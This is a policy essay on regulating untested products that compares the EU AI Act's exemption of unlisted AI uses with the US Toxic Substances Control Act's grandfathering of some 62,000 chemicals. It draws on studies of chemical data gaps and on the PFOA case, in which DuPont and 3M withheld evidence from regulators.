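# Presuming AI Applications Low-Risk: What the Record of Untested Chemicals Shows

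## What it means to presume a product safe

Any product safety law must either keep an untested product off the market until its maker supplies evidence of safety, or let the maker sell it until someone finds a danger. There is no neutral option, because a product is either on sale or it isn't. Even a law that doesn't mention untested products lets companies go on selling them by default.

A presumption of safety is a rule that lets a company sell a product without evidence about its risks until someone shows that it is risky. Home-made cakes at a school fair are usually treated this way, since nobody inspects the kitchen until a child falls ill. In 1976 the United States Congress applied this presumption to the industrial chemicals then on the market, which numbered about 62,000 on the official list. Forty years later, after mounting criticism, it rewrote the law. In 2024 the European Union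 adopted the AI Act, which puts heavy duties on certain listed uses of artificial intelligence and few or none on the rest.

*The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation* (Krimsky, 2017) describes the two possible starting positions for regulators. They can assume that a substance is unsafe unless someone proves it safe, or that it is safe unless someone proves it unsafe. American drug law has used both. Before 1938 the government had to show that a medicine was dangerous. Then a poisonous ingredient in a drug named Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, and Congress required manufacturers to prove scientifically that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

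Krimsky points out that "prove" is a slippery word here. A single clearly harmful exposure is enough to show that a substance can cause harm, but a thousand harmless exposures do not rule out a harmful one. At most, testers can try the product under the worst plausible conditions and see whether every attempt to show a danger fails. "Proven safe" therefore always means that a product has passed a particular set of tests, and a law that demands such proof is only as good as those tests.

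A presumption of safety is a rule for acting without knowing whether a product is safe, but people can easily mistake it for knowledge that the product is safe. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the chemicals law, warned in *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals*, an archived web page, that people might think older chemicals were safer than new ones simply because fewer requirements applied to them.

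### Two burdens, and two moments to act

Arguments about untested products are often about who should carry "the burden", which can mean either of two duties. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to generate data and hand it over, regardless of who then has to convince the decision-maker. A mortgage applicant carries it when the bank asks for payslips. The burden of proof is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses if they fail. In a criminal trial the prosecutor carries it, so a jury in doubt acquits.

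Writers on chemicals often treat the burden of proof and the burden of producing evidence as the same thing. *REACH*, an overview of the EU chemicals regulation of the same name, gives the "reversal of the burden of proof" as the regulation's most distinctive feature. For most substances, though, only the burden of producing evidence moved, and a company has to submit a file of data. The European Commission's *REACH in brief* (2007) explains that registration means only that the company handed in a file and the European agency in charge did not find it incomplete. The file may still break the rules, and the company may still have missed some of the substance's properties. The burden of proof does shift for a smaller group, the substances of very high concern that need an authorisation. Applicants must demonstrate that the risks are adequately controlled or that the benefits outweigh them.

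American law can mislead in a similar way. The U.S. Code's *Findings, policy, and intent* (2019) declares it national policy that those who make chemicals should be responsible for developing information about their effects. A manufacturer that did nothing in response to this statement broke no rule, even though the statement seems to impose a heavy burden of producing evidence. As EPA's *TSCA Chemical Testing Policy* explains, the agency could require a company to run tests only after making formal findings of its own, for example that existing data showed the chemical might present an unreasonable risk.

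Hazard is a product's capacity to do harm. Risk also takes in how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so it depends on who comes into contact with the product and how. Bleach is equally hazardous in a locked cupboard and in a lemonade bottle on the kitchen floor, but the risk is far greater in the bottle. The AI Act likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Because risk varies with use, rules based on risk have to distinguish between uses, and the AI Act does so explicitly. According to the European Commission, a system's class depends on the function it performs and the purpose its maker intends for it, so the same underlying software can fall into different classes.

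The last distinction is between control before sale and control after harm. Control before sale holds a product back until someone has checked it, as a driving test holds back a new driver. Control after harm starts once the damage is visible, as when a court takes away a licence after a crash. EPA describes its programme for new chemicals as a "gatekeeper" because the agency can attach conditions to a chemical, or ban its production, before anyone sells it. A presumption of safety gives up control before sale for the products it covers. In principle a regulator can still act before anyone is hurt, but only if someone produces a warning.

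### Three laws

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) is the US law on industrial chemicals such as solvents, dyes, plastics and cleaning products. Drugs, pesticides, foods and cosmetics have their own laws. In the years before TSCA passed, new reports of chemicals causing cancer appeared in the press or on television almost every month, and the country had no list of the chemicals it made and used, as the former EPA managers Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016) recall in *Toxic Substances*. TSCA required EPA to create this list, the TSCA Inventory. A chemical on the Inventory is "existing" and any other is "new", according to EPA's *About the TSCA Chemical Substance Inventory*, and a company must notify EPA at least 90 days before making a new one. The original act let EPA restrict existing chemicals that met the legal standard of "unreasonable risk", but it did not specifically require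 EPA to review them, as Auer and colleagues note. The backlog is the existing chemicals that EPA listed without a safety review and has not reviewed since. In 2016 Congress rewrote the rules on testing, review and restriction in the Lautenberg Act.

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation. Its rule for untested products is known as "no data, no market". A company may not make or import one tonne or more of a substance a year unless it sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a registration dossier, a file on the substance's hazards and uses. Companies also had to register old substances, which ECHA phased in between 2010 and 2018.

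The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour. High-risk AI systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale, which checks that the provider has met requirements on matters like data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system is high-risk if EU product-safety law already covers it in certain ways, as with AI-based medical software, or if its intended use appears in a list, Annex III, which includes hiring and credit scoring. Chatbots and systems that generate content have a lighter duty of disclosure, and the general-purpose models on which many systems run have separate rules. Here, an unlisted application is an AI system whose use is neither banned nor high-risk. Nobody has to assess its risks under the Act before selling it. In July 2026 the EU amended the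 Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (covered in a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

### Exempt by age, exempt by kind

A product can be spared testing for two separate reasons. The phrase "letting products in untested" blurs them, and so does the word "grandfathering", which commentary on AI sometimes uses for both.

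Grandfathering means exempting products already on the market from a rule that applies to new ones. TSCA grandfathered industrial chemicals that were in commerce between 1975 and 1977. According to EPA, these chemicals went onto the Inventory without anyone considering whether they were hazardous. Two chemicals of similar structure and toxicity could be treated quite differently because one had reached the market earlier.

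The AI Act mostly exempts applications by kind, regardless of when they go on sale. A spam filter released in 2030 will be as free of the high-risk duties as one from 2020, because spam filtering isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The two exemptions have different justifications, so they fail differently. Defenders of an exemption by age appeal to fairness and continuity rather than to any opinion about danger. *Recital 177*, a passage of the AI Act's preamble on the European Commission's site, cites legal certainty, time for operators to adapt, and avoiding disruption to the market. An exemption by kind rests on an opinion about how dangerous the products are. "Most AI systems do not pose risks," the Council of the EU writes in *Artificial intelligence act*. The European Commission's *AI Act* is worded a little more carefully and says that most systems pose "limited to no risk".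 The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, includes a pyramid whose bottom layer is labelled "minimal-to-no risk (not regulated)".

These statements may well be right about spam filters and video games, the Council's own examples. But they are judgements that officials made in advance about whole kinds of product, and the Act does not require anyone to check them for each system. If a judgement is wrong, the exemption still covers every product of that kind, including those not yet invented. New products can keep joining a group exempt by kind, whereas a group exempt by age stops growing at the cut-off date and shrinks as companies stop selling its members. However, lawmakers can end an exemption by kind quickly, since one new line in the list brings in every future system of that kind, and the Commission reviews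 Annex III each year.

A law can also exempt things by kind in two ways, by listing what is exempt or by listing what is covered, and the choice determines whether it covers things nobody foresaw. REACH exempts many substances by kind, including water, oxygen and most polymers, but *REACH in brief* says that the law covers all substances unless it explicitly exempts them. REACH therefore covers a substance that no one had heard of when the EU wrote the law. Annex III instead lists what is covered, so it leaves out any use of AI that no one had heard of.

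Exempting older products from testing favours them over new ones, even though they can be the products regulators know least about. Before REACH, European rules required companies to notify and test a new chemical from as little as 10 kilograms a year, while the more than 100,000 chemicals on the market by September 1981 faced no such testing. According to *REACH in brief*, this discouraged research and steered companies towards existing substances.

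The AI Act also grandfathers some products. Under the amended text, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the high-risk duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. For example, a provider that starts selling a CV-screening tool to private employers in November 2027 may keep selling it in 2028 without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 needs one. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that once one unit has been lawfully sold, further units of the same type and model may follow "without any additional obligations", so long as the design stays the same.

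The amendment also enlarged this exemption. It moved the cut-off for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which lets in sixteen more months of products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording side by side. But the bans apply whatever a system's age, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Software also changes in a way that a molecule does not, so many exempt systems may lose their exemption at the next big update. How many will depend on what regulators accept as a significant change, which no one can know yet.

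### Five working parts

A presumption of safety has five important parts, so two laws that both presume a product safe can work very differently.

1. Entry: which products may a company sell without data, and on what ground, age or kind?
2. Data: who must produce evidence about a product, and what sets off that duty?
3. Proof: what must an authority show before it can limit a product, or what must a company show to avoid a limit?
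4. Speed of review: how fast does anyone work through the products that came in unexamined?
5. Correction: once a presumption turns out to be wrong, how does it end, for that product and for others like it?

The effect of each part depends on the others. If an authority needs strong evidence to limit a product and no company has to produce any, the product will stay presumed safe however dangerous it is, because the evidence against it will not exist. Letting products onto the market easily may do little damage where companies must report problems and the authority can act on them within months. Krimsky blames the weak record of US chemical control on several of these parts at once: the government's burden of showing unreasonable risk, its limited power to demand data, and too few staff to analyse data on thousands of chemicals, with company lawsuits adding further delay.

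Being strict on every part also has drawbacks. Krimsky prefers the rule that a substance is unsafe until proven safe, but only for "an ideal world" with no limit on staff, money or time. In practice, people may go without a useful product while it waits for a test, and a regulator busy testing spam filters has less time for riskier applications.

The most visible similarity between the AI Act and the TSCA of 1976 is that both allow most products on the market without data, though the AI Act's presumption is based mainly on a product's kind, whereas TSCA's was based on its age. Whether the AI Act also shares the features that made the chemical presumption so hard to overturn depends on how each feature worked for chemicals and how its counterpart works for AI.

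## How 62,000 chemicals were listed, and how little was known about them

Congress gave EPA until November 1977 to publish a list of every industrial chemical in American commerce, and EPA missed the deadline by nineteen months. According to *EPA Is Slow To Carry Out its Responsibility To Control Harmful Chemicals* (1980), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, agency staff could not settle whether the Inventory should be a plain list of names or a database on the whole chemical industry, or which companies should have to report.

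EPA's first proposal, in March 1977, asked companies only for the names of their chemicals. In August the agency proposed to collect more, citing Congress's stated aim of having adequate data on chemicals. The final rule, issued that December, asked for production information as well as names, but it did not ask any company what its chemicals did to people or animals.

### Who reported what

The first round of reporting ran from January to 1 May 1978. Manufacturers and bulk importers named each chemical they had made or imported for commercial purposes since January 1975. Larger firms also gave the place of production, the quantity, and whether the chemical left the site. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *First Steps in Implementing the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1978), EPA first proposed to count a company as small if its yearly sales were under $100,000, but raised the limit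 to $5 million after heavy criticism from the industry. Fewer than a fifth of chemical firms sold more than that, but they made 96% of the industry's sales. EPA expected about 5,400 companies to report, out of a possible 225,000, and estimated that those 5,400 accounted for about 95% of production.

EPA published the first edition of the TSCA Inventory on 1 June 1979, with just over 43,000 chemicals. Processors, the companies that use chemicals to make other products, and importers of chemicals in mixtures then had 210 days to report anything the manufacturers had missed. The revised edition of July 1980 listed 55,103 chemicals. EPA accepted no late reports on bulk chemicals after 19 May 1980, and none on chemicals in mixtures after 30 August, according to Hathaway, Rawson and colleagues in *The TSCA Inventory*. Corrections continued after that. The familiar figure of 62,000 comes from the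 1982 edition, and EPA's *What is the TSCA Chemical Substance Inventory?* attributes it to the initial and follow-up reporting periods together.

The 62,000 entries came from companies' reports, and nobody counted what was on the market in 1976. The list was not limited to suspicious substances, because the rule covered naturally occurring materials sold commercially, including water, air, crude oil and rocks.

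EPA had the legal power to ask about uses, exposure and health effects, but chose not to do so in the Inventory because the extra questions would burden manufacturers and delay publication. It planned to ask later, in follow-up rules starting as early as autumn 1977. It did not propose the first of these rules until February 1980, and that proposal sought exposure-related information on about 2,300 substances. Staff told GAO that the office that was meant to use the information was short of people, and that the Inventory was not yet on a computer.

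### What a listing was worth

Once a chemical was on the Inventory, any company could start making it without delay, not just the one that had reported it. This applied even to chemicals whose identities were trade secrets, which EPA listed under vague generic names. A company that could prove it intended to make such a chemical could ask EPA whether it was listed. Without this option, the company would have had to go through the procedure for new chemicals to make something a competitor was already selling.

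Listed chemicals still faced some rules. Their makers had to tell EPA if they learned of a substantial risk, and EPA could ask for health studies the makers already held. The agency could also order new tests, but only after making findings that were hard to reach without data. Production could normally continue while the tests ran. By contrast, production of an unlisted chemical could not begin until the 90-day notice period ended.

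### Why Congress drew the line at age

In 1978, Environmental Law Reporter explained the split by saying that for chemicals already in use there "presumably already exists some knowledge of potential dangers", while for new ones there was none. This goes further than the usual appeal to fairness, because it assumes that people learn about a product's dangers over years of use.

Congress had both political and practical reasons not to hold back every untested chemical. It began debating the bill in 1971, and Auer and colleagues recall that opposition from both industry and environmental groups produced a long stalemate. The stalemate ended in a set of compromises as Congress was adjourning in the election year of 1976. Under the act, EPA was not to impede innovation unduly. The country also had no list of its chemicals, so a rule that held back every untested one would have applied to an unknown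 number of products that factories were already using.

At an oversight hearing soon after TSCA passed, a member of the Senate Subcommittee on Environmental Pollution said that until then the government could only react to toxic chemicals already on sale. TSCA changed that for new chemicals but left EPA mostly reacting to the listed ones, which was tolerable if the presumed knowledge about them existed. Over the next two decades, three groups of researchers looked for that knowledge.

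### The National Research Council, 1984

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, combined the official lists of pesticides, cosmetic ingredients, drugs, food additives and Inventory chemicals. The combined list had 65,725 entries, or about 53,500 after allowing for duplicates, according to the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*. The Council's committees drew a random sample of 675 substances, then drew 100 for close study from those in the sample that had at least a minimum of toxicity information.

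The National Academies' *Data Evaluation* describes their procedure. For each of the 100 substances, they searched the literature exhaustively and compiled a dossier. They then decided which of 33 types of test the substance needed, based on how people came into contact with it. A food additive that people eat all their lives, for example, needs long feeding studies. Finally, they judged whether the existing tests were good enough to assess the hazard to health.

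A complete assessment was possible for about 18% of drugs, 10% of pesticides, 5% of food additives and 2% of cosmetic ingredients, but for none of the 40 industrial chemicals from the Inventory.

Forty is a small sample, and if 7% of such chemicals had been fully tested, a random draw of 40 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. But the committees had picked the 40 from chemicals with some data, so the Inventory as a whole was probably less well tested. They also warned that their estimates strictly applied only to well-defined substances, because they could not evaluate entries as vague as "solvent dewaxed, light paraffinic petroleum distillates".

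The statistic people usually quote from this work is that 78% of chemicals made in quantities above a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year lacked even "minimal toxicity information". This figure must rest on the larger sample, because all the chemicals in the group of 100 had that minimum. *Toxic Ignorance* (Roe, Pease and colleagues, 1997) reports it correctly in one chapter, but its summary gives it as the share that "had not had even 'minimal' toxicity testing". That is a different claim, because the committees had no access to companies' private files and said that missing information could not be used to judge how adequate the testing was.

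### *Toxic Ignorance*, 1997

Roe and colleagues wrote their report for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, to see whether anything had changed. They also looked at chemicals with volumes above a million pounds a year, of which there were about 3,000. They drew a random sample of 100 from those that had already attracted attention under major environmental laws. Regulators seldom notice a chemical about which nothing is known, so this sample should have made the record look better than it was.

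Their yardstick was a minimum set of screening tests that the governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, had agreed in 1990. They used only the part on human health:

- acute toxicity, the effect of a single dose
- toxicity from repeated doses
- damage to genes, in cell cultures and in live animals
- effects on reproduction
- effects on the developing fetus or child

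Of the 100 chemicals, 71 did not have the full set in the public record. Researchers had tested over 90% for some form of acute toxicity, usually death, but 63% had no test for cancer and 67% had none for damage to the nervous system. More than half had no test of any kind for long-term exposure, although most people are exposed to these chemicals in small amounts over a long time.

The researchers then asked two manufacturers, Dow and DuPont, to check the scores for 17 of the chemicals. The companies agreed with 15. DuPont pointed to a published study that the computer search had missed. Dow had private studies on one of its chemicals, and argued that another needed no tests of its own because its structure was so close to that of well-studied chemicals. Seventeen chemicals are too few to give a reliable error rate, and these were large firms with good records, but in both disagreements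 over the overall scores, more testing existed than the researchers had found.

*Toxic Ignorance* extrapolates its 71% to all high-volume chemicals and rounds it up to "nearly 75%" and, in one place, "approximately 75%". The rounding is harmless, but the figure describes 3,000 heavily used chemicals, not the roughly 75,000 on the Inventory by then.

### EPA's count, 1998

EPA staff searched 11 public databases for each of the 2,863 organic chemicals, excluding polymers, that companies had reported making or importing at a million pounds or more in 1990. They used the full OECD set, which also includes tests on fish, invertebrates and algae, and data on how a chemical moves and breaks down in the environment.

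EPA's *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000) reports that 43% of the chemicals (about 1,230) had no basic hazard data in public, 7% (about 200) had the full set, and the remaining half (about 1,430) had some. The industry's association, now the American Chemistry Council, ran a similar search in the same year, using some other sources, and also concluded that public data were limited.

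The 7% is compatible with the much higher 29% in *Toxic Ignorance*, because EPA required environmental data as well as health data and included chemicals that no regulator had ever looked at. Neither result supports the presumption of 1976. These were the chemicals that Americans made in the largest amounts, and after two more decades of use, most still lacked even a basic set of public screening results.

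### What "untested" can mean

The word "untested" has at least three meanings. A chemical may have gone on sale without a government review, it may lack public test results, or nobody may ever have tested it. The counts differ greatly depending on the meaning, but people quote these studies as if they had all counted the same thing.

| Meaning | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EPA did not review it before listing | about 62,000 of the 82,000 on the Inventory in 2005 | GAO |
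| EPA never required tests on it | all but fewer than 200 of those 62,000 | GAO |
| No basic results in public | 43% of 2,863 high-volume chemicals | EPA |
| Public results missing or incomplete | 93% of the same 2,863 | EPA |
| Nobody has ever tested it | not known | |

The first two rows come from GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005). They measure only what the government did, and a company may well have tested a chemical that EPA never looked at.

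Part of the gap was a failure to publish, because companies held some studies in private files. In 1978 EPA ordered companies to hand over unpublished health and safety studies on the first ten chemicals or groups of chemicals that a federal committee had recommended for testing. Dow challenged the order in court, but companies, including Dow, still submitted 368 studies. Those ten were on a priority list, so they had probably received more attention than most. After 1998 EPA invited manufacturers to fill the gaps for high-volume chemicals voluntarily, and by June 2007 they had sponsored more than 2,200 of them, according to EPA's *Basic Information*. Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues (2012), in *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals*, note that the companies used existing information as well as new animal tests. The voluntary programme was slow, though.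 *High Hopes, Low Marks*, the Environmental Defense Fund's final assessment, described it as "limping toward the finish line" more than two and a half years after the 2004 deadline for data.

Popular figures tend to mix up these meanings. *More Data on Chemical Safety*, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says that fewer than 15% of the 80,000 registered chemicals have been tested for effects on human health. That percentage depends on what counts as a test. In the *Toxic Ignorance* sample, over 90% of the chemicals count as tested if one acute study is enough, and 29% if the full basic set is required. The 80,000 is also a poor denominator, since it includes the roughly 20,000 chemicals that EPA had reviewed as new, however thinly, and many that were no longer being made.

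### How many are still in use

EPA adds a new chemical to the Inventory when a company starts to make it, but for decades chemicals stayed on the list, unmarked, after every company had stopped making them. Official reports still treated the list as if it showed which chemicals were on the market. GAO's *EPA's Efforts To Identify And Control Harmful Chemicals In Use* (1984) begins by describing nearly 60,000 chemicals as "in use", although a company could have reported a chemical in 1978 based on a single batch made in 1975.

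The Lautenberg Act of 2016 required EPA to find out which chemicals on its Inventory were in commerce. In this "inventory reset", manufacturers and importers had to report every listed chemical they had made or imported in the ten years to 21 June 2016, and processors could report too. EPA received more than 90,000 responses between August 2017 and October 2018. Cleanfax's *EPA Updates Chemicals List* reports that 40,655 chemicals were in commerce, 32,898 of them with public identities. The trade association HCPA put the share in commerce at 47% of the list. Inactive chemicals stay on the Inventory, but the reset rule requires a company to notify EPA before bringing one back, according to the National Law Review. In March 2022, the Inventory held 86,631 chemicals, of which 42,039 were active, according to EPA's *Now Available* (2022).

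The active list of about 40,000 chemicals includes both grandfathered chemicals and ones that EPA reviewed as new, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the backlog. Companies had added about 24,000 chemicals since the original 62,000. The number of grandfathered chemicals still in commerce at the reset was therefore between about 16,000, if all the additions were active, and about 40,000, if none were. A chemical counted as active if even one company had made it once in ten years, so being on the list doesn't show that a chemical was widely used. Inactive chemicals can remain in buildings or soil long after production ends.

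### How many are harmful

None of the three studies can show what share of the chemicals is harmful. The National Research Council's committees recorded whether tests existed and how good they were, but deliberately did not consider what the tests had found. They wrote that estimating the share with particular health effects would take a sample of much more than 100. Roe and colleagues, whose report is otherwise a piece of advocacy, also wrote that a lack of assurance "is only proof of ignorance".

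Tested chemicals are a poor guide to the rest. Researchers tend to test what they already suspect, so the harmful share among tested chemicals probably overstates the share among untested ones, though it is unclear by how much. Evidence of one danger also doesn't mean that anyone has looked for others. Of the 100 chemicals in *Toxic Ignorance*, 47 were on a federal register of toxic releases, which requires some evidence of harm, and 51% of those still lacked the basic set of health tests. For 36 of the National Research Council's 100 substances, the committees could not tell how much of the substance people were exposed to.

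In 1980 EPA believed that probably only a small percentage of the listed chemicals were harmful, and it may have been right. GAO pointed out that no one would know how many needed control until EPA assessed the chemicals systematically. At the time, companies had not yet tested any of them on EPA's orders.

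## What manufacturers knew and had to report: the case of PFOA

A chemical's manufacturer may know a good deal about it even when the public record is nearly empty. Perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), also called C8, is a well-documented example because lawsuits forced 3M, which made it, and DuPont, which used it, to hand over internal documents.

DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA is one of thousands of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), many of which repel water and grease and withstand heat. People call PFAS "forever chemicals" because they barely break down. PFOA also leaves the body slowly, and EPA has put its half-life in people at more than four years. *Everywhere and Forever All at Once*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, points out that companies were already selling PFAS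 when Congress passed TSCA, so the law presumed them safe and required no testing.

### What the companies found

3M studied the toxic effects of PFOA on mice in 1954, according to a court brief from Minnesota's lawsuit against the company over polluted groundwater. Lori Swanson, the state's former attorney general, presented the brief to Congress (*Testimony of Lori Swanson*, 2019). The evidence on DuPont comes mainly from *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023), which analysed 39 documents that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained by suing the company. In a 1970 memo, a DuPont employee noted that the company's laboratory had found C8 (PFOA) "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested".

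These results establish a hazard but provide little evidence about the risk to people outside a laboratory. Almost any substance is poisonous at some dose, as 3M and DuPont argued in a 1980 memo that compared C8 with table salt. By then, though, 3M knew that people were absorbing C8.

In August 1975, a scientist who had helped find an unexplained fluorine compound in human blood telephoned 3M to ask whether its fabric treatment, Scotchgard, could be the source. A 3M scientist advised him not to speculate, according to 3M's *Chronology*, an internal log. By November, 3M's laboratory had matched the compound to PFOS, a close relative of PFOA. In June 1976 it found up to 1,000 times the normal level of organic fluorine in the blood of workers at one plant, and on 26 August it identified PFOA in the blood of a supervisor there. 3M examined the exposed workers and found no illness that it could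 attribute to the chemicals, reporting "No evidence now of related health problems" in its internal slides, *Organic Fluorine Compounds in Blood* (1977).

DuPont had more reason to worry. In 1978 its company doctor was disturbed to find borderline liver results in about 60% of 31 employees who worked with C8. When a comparison with unexposed staff also showed a high rate of raised liver enzymes, DuPont had two laboratories examine the samples and adopted the more permissive of their definitions of normal. The company also surveyed eight pregnancies among its workers. Two of the babies had eye defects, and a third had PFAS in its cord blood. In 1981 a 3M study found eye changes in the fetuses of rats dosed with C8. DuPont moved women away from the chemical but told staff it knew of no evidence of birth defects from C8 at DuPont.

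Eight pregnancies are too few to prove much, and the animal evidence was mixed. 3M's 1997 safety data sheet, an exhibit to Swanson's testimony, states that the ammonium salt of PFOA caused no malformations in rats or rabbits. The sheet also carried a cancer warning, which 3M removed that year, according to Swanson.

Meanwhile, PFOA had reached people who had never worked with it. In 1987 DuPont understood that tap water in homes near Washington Works contained more PFOA than the company's community guideline of one part per billion. It confirmed this in 1988 and 1991.

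Some of the science was public. The scientists who had contacted 3M reported PFOA in pooled human plasma in a 1977 journal article, 3M's medical director published a study of workers' blood in 1980, and by the late 1980s researchers were warning in print that PFOA might be a severe health risk. But there was little published research, especially early on. Gaber and colleagues searched for papers on the toxicity of these chemicals up to 2002 and found 595, only 66 of them from before 1980. Their 39 documents are a small set obtained by a plaintiff's lawyer, so they are better evidence of what DuPont knew than of how typical its conduct was.

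### The duty to tell EPA

Under section 8(e) of TSCA, a company that obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must immediately inform EPA, unless it knows that EPA already has the information. This duty covers both old and new chemicals, so it was one of the few protections left once a chemical was on the Inventory.

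However, the company itself first judges whether a risk is substantial, and it has a financial interest in the answer. Duties to report AI incidents raise the same problem. DuPont did not send EPA its 1981 blood data, the first direct human evidence that PFOA passes from mother to fetus. It later argued that the data merely confirmed similar animal results it had already submitted. EPA considered the data highly significant because until then it had only animal results.

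Section 8(e) also applies only to information that a company obtains and does not require testing, so a company that runs no test has nothing to report. In a 1988 memo among Swanson's exhibits, a 3M employee explained why a division had earlier refused to test whether two fluorochemical products would break down in the environment. One reason was that it "couldn't see a benefit of generating this negative data". The tests were for European detergent rules, but a duty to report without a duty to test creates the same incentive not to test.

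A company that reports can still choose what to emphasise. In May 1998 3M told EPA that it had found PFOS in the blood of animals. Richard Purdy, a 3M environmental specialist who resigned the following March, complained in a letter that the report omitted the most important fact, which was that some of the animals were eaglets too young to have eaten anything but fish their parents had caught in remote lakes. This pointed to widespread contamination. The letter is one employee's account, and EPA learned of the complaint because Purdy sent the agency a copy.

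### How EPA found out about PFOA

EPA asked DuPont for its toxicological information on PFOA in May 1997, under the plant's hazardous waste permit. DuPont's reply left out the 1981 data. Bilott, who was suing DuPont on behalf of people living near the plant, sent EPA the documents on 6 March 2001, almost twenty years after the company obtained the data.

EPA (2004) announced its case against DuPont that July, and the two sides settled in December 2005, by which time there were eight counts, seven of them under section 8(e). In the settlement papers on its website, EPA (2013) put the theoretical maximum penalty for the 1981 data alone at $183.8 million, based on 7,204 days at $25,000 or $27,500 a day. DuPont paid $10.25 million, EPA's largest civil administrative penalty up to then, and agreed to spend $6.25 million on research and school chemistry projects, but the two sums together came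 to less than 2% of its yearly revenue from PFOA. DuPont admitted no liability, and its general counsel said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently, according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*.

EPA settled for so little partly because its legal position had weakened over time. Civil penalties have a five-year time limit. EPA argued that each day DuPont failed to report was a new violation, but if a judge had counted only the last five years, EPA could have won at most $16.6 million on the 1981 data. In that case, concealing the data for longer than five years would not have increased the maximum penalty. The tap water count was weaker still, because EPA had run an amnesty-like audit programme for unreported data in the 1990s and had described it so unclearly that the judge had "great difficulty making sense of" one of the agreements.

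EPA's *3M Company Settlement* describes a milder case. After a company-wide audit, 3M disclosed violations to EPA and paid $1,521,481 for 244 counts, including late reports of substantial risk, or about $6,200 a count. It neither admitted nor denied the violations. The audit also led 3M to submit 174 studies, according to EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order*.

Enforcement had some effect. According to EPA, Section 8(e) reports and other useful submissions from industry rose significantly after the agency filed its first complaint against DuPont. DuPont also sent EPA 41 boxes of papers during the negotiations, but the agency already had most of their contents. The reporting system had therefore given EPA some information, but the agency learned of the most important evidence on PFOA from a lawyer.

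### The C8 health study

The study that linked PFOA to human disease also came out of a lawsuit. To settle a class action by its neighbours, DuPont agreed to pay for an investigation by independent epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel. The C8 Health Project gathered data from about 69,000 residents of the polluted area in Ohio and West Virginia, and the panel examined whether PFOA was associated with particular diseases.

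From 2011 the panel's reports linked PFOA to kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis (a bowel disease) and high blood pressure in pregnancy, according to Gaber and colleagues. Minnesota's brief has a longer list that includes thyroid disease, heart disease and weaker responses to vaccines, but Minnesota compiled it as a plaintiff, and Gaber and colleagues attribute the vaccine finding to a separate review. The panel's study was observational, so it could not prove on its own that PFOA caused these diseases, and the panel wrote of "probable links". It was still far stronger evidence than DuPont's data on 31 employees and eight pregnancies. More than 3,500 people later settled injury claims for $670.7 million, about 65 times the penalty DuPont paid to EPA.

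### Studies without names

TSCA also lets companies claim that information they submit is confidential, which stops EPA from publishing it. PFOA's name was public, and the key studies stayed hidden because DuPont never submitted them, but confidentiality claims did hide other chemicals in the same case. Three of the counts concerned 1997 tests in which DuPont had rats inhale fluorinated chemicals, and the company claimed the identities of all three chemicals as confidential. EPA could therefore tell the public that DuPont withheld evidence of substantial risk but not which chemicals were involved, so its account is of no use to someone who worked with one of them.

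Secrecy also slowed outside scientists. In September 1975 Donald Taves, one of the researchers who had found the fluorine compound in blood, asked 3M to open a file it had submitted to the Food and Drug Administration on a product called FC-807. 3M refused, and a year later its own laboratory fed FC-807 to mice and found PFOS in their blood.

Many chemicals in commerce still have no public identity; at the inventory reset, the share was nearly one in five. The Lautenberg Act lets companies keep claiming confidentiality, but they must now justify most claims when they make them, and EPA must review those that conceal the identity of a chemical on the market. Most claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again.

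### The reporting rule that has yet to start

In December 2019 Congress ordered EPA to collect data from every company that had made or imported PFAS in any year since 2011. EPA finished the rule in October 2023. Companies must report what they made, how much, how it was used and disposed of, workers' exposure, and effects on health and the environment (Bergeson 2026, *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*). Compliance would cost them nearly a billion dollars in all.

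The rule removes one weakness of section 8(e), because a company must hand over the information it has whether or not it considers the risk substantial. However, the rule still does not require any new tests.

So far it has produced no data. Companies were to start reporting in November 2024. EPA moved the date to July 2025, then to April 2026, and then to 31 January 2027 at the latest (EPA, *Modification to the Start of the Submission Period*, 2026). The early delays occurred because the online reporting system was not ready. EPA also wanted time to consider changes it proposed in November 2025, which would exempt imported articles, byproducts and impurities, among other things. On 5 August 2026 the Senate voted 48–50 against a resolution to undo the third delay (Borst, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*, 2026). On 3 December the consultancy Sagentia Regulatory (2026)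 still expected reporting to open in early 2027, more than seven years after Congress asked for the data.

### From first evidence to first limit

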